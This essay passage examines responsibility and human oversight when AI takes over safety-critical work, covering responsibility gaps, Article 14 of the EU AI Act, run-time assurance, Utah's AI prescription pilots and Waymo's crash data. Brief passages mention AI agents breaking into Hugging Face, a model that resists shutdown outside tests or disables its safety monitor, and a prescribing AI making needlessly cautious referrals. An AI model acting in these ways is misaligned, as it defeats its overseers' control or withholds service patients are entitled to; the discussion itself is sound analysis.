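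Learning machines do not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a robot pet that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, and then gallops into a small child. Its maker did not program it to gallop, and the parents who switched it on could not have known that it would. Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. Neither the maker nor the parents had that control, so no person can fairly be blamed for the harm, which Matthias calls a responsibility gap. A good record does not close this gap. Even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, that figure does not settle who should answer when one of the others fails.

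The gap may be narrower than this example suggests. A person can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing exactly how it will turn out. Someone who lets a large, untrained dog loose in a playground is to blame if it knocks over a child, even though they could not predict which one. Matthias accepts part of this, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without warning of its dangers. Experience also narrows the gap. After its recall report in June 2026, Waymo could foresee another incursion into a work zone, even if it could not predict where. If a gap remains, it covers new kinds of failure by machines whose makers took reasonable care.

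*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) divides the problem into four. It may be hard to find anyone who deserves blame, anyone who can explain the harm to the victim, or any official who can account for it to the public, and engineers may not see preventing such harms as their job. These gaps have different causes, and some are failures of organisation or law that better engineering would not fix. Matthias later put more emphasis on such failures. According to The Irish Times (2023), he thought that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". If a company could have prevented a harm but escapes the consequences because it is powerful, somebody is to blame, and the problem is a lack of enforcement.

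Matthias thought people could not realistically do without learning machines, and he asked for changes in morality and law instead of asking people to give the machines up. Someone who uses the responsibility gap to argue for a ban must therefore also assume that having a person to blame is worth losing the lives the machine would save.

### When the wrong person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on somebody who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers.

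One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Misled by this and other instruments, they cut back the emergency water that would have kept the reactor cool. This was the decisive error, and early accounts of the accident concentrated on it, but the panel's designers had not given the operators a direct indication of whether the valve was closed.

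Elish's argument creates a difficulty for people who want a human overseer. A hospital could satisfy them by having a doctor sign all 200 recommendations an AI makes during a seven-hour shift, which leaves about two minutes for each. If the doctor cannot check the AI's reasoning, the signature adds little safety but gives the hospital and the AI's maker somebody to blame. Requiring a person is therefore not enough, and a rule that requires nothing more may be worse than no rule, because it hides the absence of control.

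### Meaningful human control

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test of whether human control is real. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments used it without agreeing on what it meant. Their account has two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If the reasons or the facts change, its behaviour changes with them.
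- **Tracing.** For whatever the system does, at least one person involved in designing or using it understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The car that tried to pass the patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 failed the first condition, because the officers' reason for slowing traffic did not affect what the car did. The doctor who signs 200 recommendations a day fails the second, because the doctor is aware of being responsible but cannot know enough about the system to be fairly held responsible. If nobody else at the hospital or the manufacturer meets the second condition either, the arrangement lacks meaningful human control, even though a human approves every decision.

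A machine can also pass this test with nobody watching it. An airport shuttle that stops whenever something is on the track responds to the reason that matters most, and its engineers may understand it well enough to take responsibility for it. Control in this sense depends more on how people design and manage the whole system than on whether someone is at the controls. This makes the position much more practical for driving, where there is no time for a person to approve each action.

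The account is less helpful with opaque systems. Somebody has to find out whether the system responds to the right reasons or to something that usually accompanies them, even though tracking does not require anyone to explain each decision. The pneumonia program seemed to respond to how ill patients were, but it was partly responding to how well hospitals had treated them. The conditions also do not settle whose reasons should count. A passenger late for a flight, a road worker and a traffic officer want different things from the same car, and somebody must rank their wishes before engineers can build it to respond to them.

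### Compensation without blame

The writer David Weinberger argued in 2018 that people ask too much of explanations. In his view, the public should decide what a system is for, such as reducing road deaths, and how much else to give up for it. Regulators can then check whether the system achieves this. When it hurts someone, no-fault compensation can pay the victim without anyone having to prove fault or explain the machine's behavior.

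Such arrangements already exist. New Zealand has covered people injured in accidents without regard to fault since 1974. The United States has a fund for people injured by certain vaccines, financed by a tax on each dose. Matthias himself notes that societies use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. For victims of an opaque machine, such a scheme could be much better than a system based on fault. Under a fault-based system, they might have to prove that a network with billions of parameters was defective, against a company with far more money and all the data, and many would lose or never sue.

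But a fund can weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose ten companies run equal fleets of driverless cars and share the cost of compensation equally. One of them could spend $2 million to fix a fault that would otherwise cause a death, for which the fund would pay $10 million. The company's share of that payment would be only $1 million, so it would lose money by fixing the fault. Regulators can restore the incentive by charging each company for the harm its own cars do, as insurers charge bad drivers more. They need to know only which company's car was involved, so this solution is compatible with Weinberger's view.

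Compensation is less able to supply the other things people want from blame. A fund can keep paying victims of the same fault without anyone having to find it. Investigators could look for the fault separately, but they would need the understanding that compensation was meant to make unnecessary. A bereaved family may also want someone to admit that the death was wrong, which a no-blame payment does not do. And if a company knew of a danger and ignored it, treating the death as bad luck would be unjust. Weinberger's reply therefore deals well with the cost of harm but mostly doesn't address wrongdoing. How much that matters depends on how often someone has done wrong, since money may be all that anybody owes when a careful maker could not have foreseen the failure.

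### Decisions that nobody can question

Apart from helping to prevent accidents, explanations let people dispute decisions made about them. Suppose a hospital lets a program decide who gets its last intensive-care bed, and the program is right in 96 cases out of 100. A patient it turns away may be one of the four mistakes. If the hospital can give reasons, the patient's family can object that the program used an old test result or missed a second illness. If the hospital can offer only the 96% figure, the family has nothing to dispute, because the figure is true even if the program was wrong about this patient.

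The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree when somebody else can interfere in their lives without having to answer to them, even if that person treats them well, as a kind master might treat a slave. On this view, a machine may wrong people who cannot challenge its decisions, even if those decisions are excellent. Samuel would presumably have objected that a machine has no will and so cannot be anyone's master. That seems right, but Pettit's concern then applies to the hospital, which does have power over the patient and cannot justify how it has used it.

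Wiener also compared machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought no slave could be completely both. In his example, a clever Greek slave must often have directed the less intelligent Roman who owned him. People who follow a machine's advice because it is usually right could lose control of their affairs in a similar way, even if the machine never disobeys them.

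This reason is strongest when other people impose the machine's decision on someone. In Geoffrey Hinton's example, a cancer patient who knows the odds freely chooses an opaque AI surgeon, so a ban would reduce that patient's control over their own life. A patient whom a machine refuses a hospital bed has made no such choice. Pedestrians are somewhere in between, since they did not agree to share the street with driverless cars, but they never agreed to share it with drunk drivers either. An explanation would not help them in the second before a collision, but they can reasonably demand a say in whether the cars may use the street. Giving them that say does not require anyone to explain each turn of the wheel.

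### Weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Many people would refuse to use them even if they performed better than soldiers, which makes them a useful test of whether results are all that matters.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. But the programmers may have warned that the aircraft could choose wrong targets, and the commander who sent it could not control which ones it chose. Blaming the aircraft makes no sense, because nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly take responsibility for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical. Matthias had described the same gap in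 responsibility three years earlier, but without Sparrow's premise about just war.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, however, has argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they need not shoot first to protect themselves and do not act out of fear or revenge. Suppose he is right, and that in similar battles soldiers would wrongly kill 30 civilians and machines would wrongly kill 10. Following Sparrow's principle would then mean that 20 more civilians died so that somebody could be held responsible for the killings.

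Opponents of autonomous weapons have reasons besides the question of who is to blame. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a decision to kill should come from someone who can grasp what it means to die, and that a machine cannot. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that states ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. It also proposed banning those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which would rule out many opaque systems however well they had performed.

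For some weapons, people could not choose the controller with the better results, because there would be no results to compare. Wiener expected that learning machines might one day decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. They could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough wars to teach them would probably wipe out humanity. They would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might pursue a win on points even if the nation did not survive.

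The reasons for refusing to use autonomous weapons do not apply easily to autonomous systems in taxis and hospitals. A weapon is meant to kill, and its target gains nothing from its accuracy, whereas a driverless car is meant to avoid hurting anyone and makes the pedestrians it endangers safer. Someone can consistently believe that no machine should decide to kill a person and that a machine should drive the school bus. Still, the refusal to use autonomous weapons shows that many people care about who makes the decision and who is responsible for it, as well as how many people die. Since they accept that these concerns matter for weapons, they need to say how much they should matter elsewhere.

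### Putting the position into rules

The European Union has written a version of this position into Article 14 of its AI Act. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include programs that sort emergency patients and safety components of some products. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

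- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. On paper, this meets much of Elish's concern, because an overseer with all these abilities is not powerless. The rules do not require a person to approve each decision or the maker to explain it, so an opaque system could comply if its overseers knew its limits well enough. The last item on the list also assumes that the system can halt in a safe state. A program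 that sorts patients can stop and let a nurse take over, but an aircraft cannot simply stop in flight.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. Even then, Article 14 will not apply everywhere people want it to. Cars and aircraft come under their own safety laws, which lawmakers are to adapt to the Act's requirements later, and the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

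On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that places similar demands on its own AI models. They must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways that people can understand, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Under the draft, a model that breaks the code has failed, even if it completes its task. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called the July break-in by some 700 OpenAI agents at the software platform Hugging Face a "warning shot". Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide models from 2027.

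Microsoft planned six weeks of public comment on the code, and Suleyman said the company would then use it to train its models. Article 14 obliges companies to equip a human overseer, whereas Microsoft's code calls for the model to cooperate with one. That cooperation is valuable because a stop button is of little use against software that works around it. But training does not insert a rule that engineers can later look up, so they would have to test whether a model had learned to accept shutdown. A model might accept it in every test and still resist it in a situation nobody had tried. Even a model that always stops when told to can act so fast that it does the damage before anyone tells it to stop.

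## The case for handing over under conditions

Some people would let a machine take over a safety-critical task only after it has met certain conditions. They agree that nobody should die because a machine that could have saved them was rejected for being unexplainable, and that an opaque machine may fail in ways its record doesn't reveal. But they doubt that having a person watch the machine protects much against such failures. They would rather set a high standard for handing over the task, put hard limits on what the machine can do, and rely on institutions that can take the task away from it.

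### The dangerous middle

In 2019 John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan of the University of Otago argued that it is dangerous to have a person watch over a mostly reliable machine. People come to trust such a machine and tend to stop checking it, but it still makes errors that matter. The danger is smaller when a machine often fails, because people stay alert, and when it almost never fails, because there are few errors to miss.

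Suppose that a hospital must check 1,000 prescriptions, and that a pharmacist working alone would make 15 dangerous errors. The hospital could buy one of three machines:

| Who checks | Errors the machine makes | Errors the pharmacist catches | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | None | None | 15 |
| Plainly fallible machine, and a pharmacist who checks everything | 100 | 90 | 10 |
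| Mostly reliable machine, and a pharmacist who seldom checks | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Nearly perfect machine, and a pharmacist who has stopped checking | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Replacing the plainly fallible machine with the mostly reliable one doubles the harm, although the new machine makes fewer than a third as many errors. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the pharmacist's attention falling faster than the machine's errors. If the pharmacist still caught 25 of the 30 errors, the mostly reliable machine would be safer. Measurement is therefore needed to tell whether a particular task has a dangerous middle range of reliability, and how wide that range is.

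A machine that made only 12 errors would do better than the pharmacist even if nobody checked it. By this arithmetic, the dangerous machines are those that perform worse than people but well enough that people stop checking them. Zerilli and colleagues, however, would generally not let a sophisticated machine replace an expert in safety-critical work unless it makes considerably fewer errors. This margin is sensible because tests may overstate the machine's accuracy, and because a pharmacist who has stopped checking prescriptions will be out of practice when it breaks down.

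### Three ways around it

Zerilli and colleagues think nobody can cure this complacency, so designers have to work around it. They can use a plainly fallible tool, automate only separable parts of the task, wait until the machine is clearly better than people, or combine these options.

Deliberately choosing a fallible tool can make sense if it draws on information that people lack, such as patterns in thousands of past cases, and its obvious mistakes keep its users thinking. The user still has to make the whole decision, so the tool saves little work. Employers can also keep staff alert when using a better machine by secretly adding errors to its output to see whether they notice, a practice called catch trials. Zerilli and colleagues worry that as each update makes a fallible tool a little more trustworthy, its users may come to rely on it while it still makes mistakes they need to catch,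 without anyone having decided that they should.

Border control is their example of splitting a task. Deciding whether to admit a traveller involves checking the passport, clearing customs and looking for drugs. Automatic gates at some airports check passports, while officers and sniffer dogs do the rest. The officers can then concentrate on people and luggage, but only if they don't have to watch the gates. If the gates accept forged passports often enough to matter, somebody must watch them, and people watch a trusted machine even less closely when they have other work to do. Each automated part must therefore meet the same standard as a machine that does the whole job. Splitting the task makes that standard easier to meet, because a machine is more likely to excel at comparing a face with a photograph than at judging who should enter a country.

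Some tasks are hard to divide between people and machines. An officer who handles a passport may notice that its holder seems unsure of their own date of birth, a clue that an automated gate may miss. Driving is even harder to divide, because a Level 2 car leaves the driver to watch the road, a job that Zerilli and colleagues think people do badly.

New Zealand's no-fault accident scheme, which receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them, planned to split the work between a program and its staff. The program, built on 12 million past claims, would approve simple ones, such as a cut that needed stitches, and pass the rest to staff. As an extra safeguard, it could not reject any. If it made a mistake, the scheme might pay a claim it should have refused, but no injured person would lose cover because of the program. This safeguard works only where one kind of error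 does little harm. It can work for a program that can send patients to a doctor but never send them home, but not for a car, which can cause a crash by braking as well as by failing to brake.

The option of waiting needs a threshold, and Zerilli and colleagues describe theirs both as near perfect and as better than human. A machine can be better than human and still far from perfect. A program that predicted rulings of the US Supreme Court was right 75% of the time, against 60% for a group of legal experts. Zerilli and colleagues treat both this program and the automatic gearbox, which is close to perfect, as machines that people can safely leave alone.

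The gearbox and the prediction program can be left alone for different reasons. Nobody needs to watch the gearbox closely because it makes almost no errors. An inattentive lawyer using the prediction program would miss many errors, and the best defence of relying on it is that lawyers making their own predictions would make even more. This second reason supports accepting a machine once it is safer than people by some margin. Requiring near perfection is much stricter. In hard tasks such as diagnosis, machines may never meet that standard, and patients would continue to suffer from doctors' errors.

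Waymo's cars may well meet the comparative standard on the roads where they have mostly driven, but their low overall crash rate does not show that they meet it at roadworks. Applying the standard to a task under stated conditions makes more sense than applying it to a machine as a whole. California did something similar when it closed only its freeways to the cars.

### A simple guard for a complex machine

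Even a machine that has passed a demanding threshold may do something nobody has seen it do before. Engineers can limit the damage with run-time assurance, in which a simple program that people have verified takes over from a complex one when a safety limit is about to be crossed. The computer scientist Lui Sha, who developed an early version in the 1990s, described the idea as using simplicity to control complexity. It works in four steps:

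1. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A monitor works out whether the action would bring the system too close to a written safety limit.
3. A switching rule lets the action go ahead if a backup controller could still recover afterwards. Otherwise it gives control to the backup.
4. The backup, which is simple enough for engineers to verify, brings the system to a safe state.

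For example, an airport shuttle might have a top speed of 10 metres a second and brakes that slow it by 2 metres a second every second. At top speed, it needs five seconds and 25 metres to stop. The monitor checks the track ten times a second, and the shuttle can travel another metre between checks. Engineers add a few metres for worn brakes and set the monitor to brake whenever an obstacle is less than 30 metres ahead.

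At each check, if the obstacle is at least 30 metres away, the shuttle can run for another tenth of a second and still stop in time. If the obstacle is closer, the brakes come on. A shuttle that starts at a safe distance can therefore never reach a point where braking is too late, whatever the neural network proposes. Engineers can prove this without knowing anything about the network, and the proof still holds if they replace the network with a worse one.

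The guarantee is better than a track record in one way, because it covers situations nobody has tested. It also partly addresses Norbert Wiener's complaint that people understand fast machines too late to correct them, because people understand the monitor in advance and it acts as fast as the machine. Some American fighter aircraft use a related system that pulls them up when they are about to hit the ground.

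But the proof assumes that the sensors detect the obstacle, the brakes work, the network has no way to switch off the monitor, and the obstacle stays still. If someone steps onto the track ten metres ahead of a shuttle at full speed, no monitor can prevent a collision, because the shuttle needs 25 metres to stop. And the guarantee covers only the hazard in the rule, so a shuttle that never hits anything could still close its doors on a passenger's arm.

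Run-time assurance is much weaker when there is no safe state to fall back to. A shuttle can stop on its track, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, so its backup must be able to fly. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which backed up its main flight-control rules with a simpler set based on the older 747's. A backup that can do most of the job is more complex and harder to verify than a brake. Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that stops in its lane on a freeway may cause a collision, and a patient whose insulin pump shuts down may be seriously ill within hours.

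The method also fails when nobody can write the limit as a rule that a simple program can check. A program can check "Stay 30 metres from any obstacle" by measuring distance. "Do not enter a closed work zone" is also clear to a person, but a program must recognise the closure from cones, signs, parked trucks and workers' gestures. That generally takes another neural network, which makes the monitor opaque too. Engineers could use a cruder rule, such as stopping for anything unexpected in the road, but the car might stop so often that it became a hazard. A wrong diagnosis is even harder to guard against, because a monitor has no measurement, like distance to an obstacle, that shows how close the machine is to making one.

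In medicine, people can still write down some of the limits. In another Utah pilot, the company Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. The AI may not renew controlled drugs or change a dose. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it must pass a patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, pregnancy or signs of mania, or if the patient asks for a person. This resembles run-time assurance with a clinician as the fallback. A simple program can check whether a patient has ticked a box for pregnancy. But signs of mania may appear only in how a patient answers, and if the same AI that writes the renewals has to notice them, there is no independent monitor.

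### Handing over in stages

Where nobody can write an adequate limit, a regulator can let the machine take over gradually and stop the handover if things go wrong. Utah began doing this on October 5, 2026 with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments to adults. A patient answers questions about their medical history and scans their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that go on the skin. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's clinicians handle other drugs. Patients with severe or complicated acne see a human doctor, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

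The physicians' role shrinks in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes from the company's announcement:

| Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | The AI issues prescriptions, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
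| Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of each month's prescriptions, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician | None given |

Becker's Hospital Review reported that the final samples would be weekly. The AI can move to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians in 95% of cases, it causes no serious harm, and the state approves in writing.

Doctors in training also earn independence gradually, but their supervisors know roughly how people learn. A trainee who handles 100 varied cases well has probably understood something that will help with the next one. A neural network may have passed the same 100 cases by relying on a feature that is missing from the 101st, so its early success is weaker evidence. Nolla says it tested the app on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which helps to the extent that those cases resembled those of the patients the app now treats.

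The requirement of no serious harm is also less demanding than it sounds. An AI that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 would still have about a 60% chance of getting through 500 patients without seriously harming any. This is probably acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but the same number of patients would provide much weaker evidence of safety for heart drugs. The pilot is a sensible first test of handing over in stages, though it provides only limited evidence about handing over anything dangerous.

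Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, objected to Utah's earlier prescription pilots because human review in such schemes becomes episodic instead of continuous. If Zerilli and colleagues are right, though, continuous review gets worse as reviewers come to trust the machine, and a physician who studies 100 cases carefully may find more faults than one who glances at 1,000. But sampling finds rare faults slowly. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician examines a random 10%, a fault that affects ten prescriptions has about a 65% chance of appearing in that month's sample, and a fault that affects two has about a 19% chance. Reviewing every side effect, as the acne pilot requires, catches some of the faults that sampling misses, but only after they have hurt someone.

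The pilot makes it clearer who is responsible for such injuries. The state's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), forbids the company to disclaim legal liability for harm caused by the AI's output. Nolla accepted this before anyone knew what errors the app would make. A victim may still have to prove a case in court, but the company cannot avoid liability by citing terms that the patient clicked through.

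### Agreement with doctors

Utah measures its machines mainly by how often physicians agree with them. This is quick and inexpensive, but it cannot show that a machine is better than the physicians. Suppose physicians are right in 80 cases out of 100 and a machine is right in 96. The machine must be right and the physicians wrong in at least 16 cases, so the two can agree in at most 84. This much better machine would fail the 95% test, while one that copied the physicians' mistakes would pass. Agreement is a reasonable test of whether a machine follows ordinary practice, which may be enough for acne. But a regulator needs to know what happened to the patients to judge whether a machine has reached the threshold that Zerilli and colleagues have in mind.

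Even the rate of agreement depends on how people count it. In January 2026 Utah let a company called Doctronic begin using AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, when the AI recommended a renewal, the first physician to review it agreed 91% of the time. In most of the other cases, a second physician thought the first had been wrong to ask for more information, and in 97% of all cases at least one of the two approved. Under the acne pilot's 95% standard, the system would fail on the first figure and pass on the second. The physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

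The state has not settled on one standard either. Legion's AI must agree with physicians in more than 98% of its first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. A stricter rule makes sense for psychiatric drugs, but 95%, 98% and 99% are all judgements about acceptable risk, which measurement alone cannot settle.

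Doctronic's AI also declined to renew 28% of the prescriptions and referred them to a physician. Physicians thought 31% of these referrals were too cautious, or about 9% of all cases. The state's AI office was content with that and wrote that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget. A needless referral wastes some time, but a wrong renewal may injure someone. However, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. The tuned system would be somewhat different from the one the physicians reviewed, so a careful regulator would return it to the previous stage after any significant change.

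Results also come in slowly. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to figures from the radio station KUER cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). A staged handover that spreads a few hundred cases over many drugs may produce little evidence about any one drug.

### Who decides that the machine is ready

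State and federal law do not ordinarily let an AI program handle prescriptions. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements for Doctronic and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled it would not intervene. This left the decision to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024 to let companies test AI under temporary exemptions.

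The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live. In April it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that a refill is also a chance to adjust the dose, notice side effects and ask whether the drug still works, and that patients who miss these checks may stay on a poor treatment for years. Officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wrote that physicians were still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the AI also had to ask about side effects and whether the drug was working. They reminded the board that its role was advisory.

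The officials had a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because the AI was not yet acting alone, but the board's complaint about being left out was harder to answer. Both sides had an interest in when a machine was judged ready. The board's members are physicians and physician assistants, whose work the machines might take over, and the AI office exists to let companies try new products. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group, and board members helped develop the acne pilot. The office's critics can now be heard before a machine goes into use, though the office still makes the decision.

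### Institutions instead of overseers

Ben Green wants the public to have a much larger say in such decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and fourteen require that officials keep their discretion. The other seven, including the draft of the EU's AI Act, call for "meaningful" oversight, though none defines the word precisely.

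Green thinks all three approaches fail because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Giving the official real discretion doesn't help if the official overrides the algorithm in the wrong cases. The rules may even do harm by reassuring the public about algorithms that no agency should have adopted. In Green's view, an agency that would not trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections should improve it or stop using it.

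Such rules also let the people who chose an algorithm blame the people who used it. Detroit police once arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong match from a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the companies behind the system also blamed the investigators. But the detectives had not chosen to buy the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. Before the police used the system, Green would have asked the chief to defend the decision to buy it.

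His proposal has two stages. In the first, the agency must justify in writing any use of an algorithm in the decision. It must show that the use does not violate basic rights, that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion, and that the algorithm has passed rigorous tests for that task. If the plan relies on a human overseer, the agency must also show through experiments that people can oversee the algorithm, testing first ordinary volunteers and then the professionals who will do the job. In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the plan before the agency can go ahead. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

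Utah meets part of this standard. Companies must submit a detailed safety plan, the state reviews it, and the legislature authorised the program as a whole. But the public does not vote on each machine, and much of the argument can take place after launch, as the medical board's letter shows.

Green wrote mainly about courts, police and welfare offices, where officials have to weigh conflicting aims in individual cases. Much of driving requires less of this discretion, and Green would leave decisions that need little of it mostly to the algorithm, if it is trustworthy. Public approval of self-driving cars is still valuable, because pedestrians have no other chance to accept or refuse them. But a vote cannot establish how often the cars crash, and news coverage of one accident may lead voters to reject a machine that would have saved lives. Approval works best after independent testers have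 measured the risks, so that the public can decide which to accept and for what benefit.

The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II takes a similar view of individual overseers in medicine. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before acting on it (BMJ Future Health, 2026). In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), Price argues that physicians are poorly prepared to do this. According to Michigan Law's summary, he finds that clinicians are often unavailable, ineffective or both. They may know little about how AI fails, and in a rushed clinic they have little time to look for failures.

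Price's proposals appear in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. For now, he would give clinicians a limited and clearly defined role in checking AI, with training and continuing support. In the long run, he wants regulators to test medical AI with as little help from clinicians as possible, and experts to examine random samples of its work once it is in use. If a program passes only because a specialist corrects it during the trial, it may be dangerous in a clinic that has no specialist. One that passes without help could work in clinics with or without specialists, including those in the poor rural areas that Matthias had in mind for his lung cancer program.

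Testing a machine alone does not show whether it will work everywhere. Price cites a program that detected pneumonia on X-rays at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. Doctors at the other hospitals might not have noticed, so relying on them to oversee the program would have been a poor safeguard. But a national test could also miss the problem if it left out hospitals like theirs. Small hospitals are the least able to run their own tests and have the most to gain from a machine that needs no specialist. For them, Price's plan depends on someone else paying for the trials and random checks. Regulators could require the manufacturer to pay as a condition of sale.

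## How a machine is shown to be safer than people

Anyone who would hand a task to a machine once it is safer than people needs a way to tell when it is safer. In 2017 there was no accepted way to do this for driverless cars, but they have since driven far enough in ordinary traffic for researchers to compare them with human drivers.

### Counting crashes

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.01 crashes per million miles that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with an estimated 0.21 for human drivers, a 95% reduction. That is about 3 crashes in total, where human drivers would have had about 58. The cars also had 82% fewer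 crashes that caused any injury and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The human figure is an estimate, which Waymo's researchers build in five steps:

1. They take police crash records and estimates of miles driven for the areas where the cars operate.
2. They leave out freeways and keep only passenger vehicles.
3. They count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. The second rate is the one to compare with a taxi fleet's.
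4. They raise the human rate of injury crashes, because police never hear of about 32% of them. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
5. They give more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.

The researchers cannot adjust for time of day because they have no figures for human mileage by hour. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison is unfair to the taxis if they do more of their driving then than other cars do. The taxis are also newer than most cars, which favours them. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared its insurance claims over 25 million miles with those of newer human-driven cars. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so modern safety equipment explains little of the gap.

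Quartz reports that critics have asked for more independent evaluations because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo does publish the data behind its figures, and anyone can check its crash counts against the reports it must file with the road-safety regulator NHTSA. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said in an update from Waymo (2026) that similar results in different cities help support the conclusions. The human benchmark involves more judgement than the crash counts, so a second benchmark from someone other than Waymo is useful.

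### The insurers' count

IIHS, which American car insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars with no human driver had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The figure comes from *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). They read company reports of 736 crashes and kept the 159 that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, which had covered about 50 million miles by the end of 2024. Their rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

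| Compared with human drivers | Injury crashes to June 2026, Waymo | Injury crashes to 2024, Teoh and colleagues | All police-reportable crashes to 2024, Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 81% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 76% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 77% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | None recorded | 3% more |
| Atlanta | 87% fewer | Not covered | Not covered |
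| All areas | 82% fewer | 81% fewer | 68% fewer |

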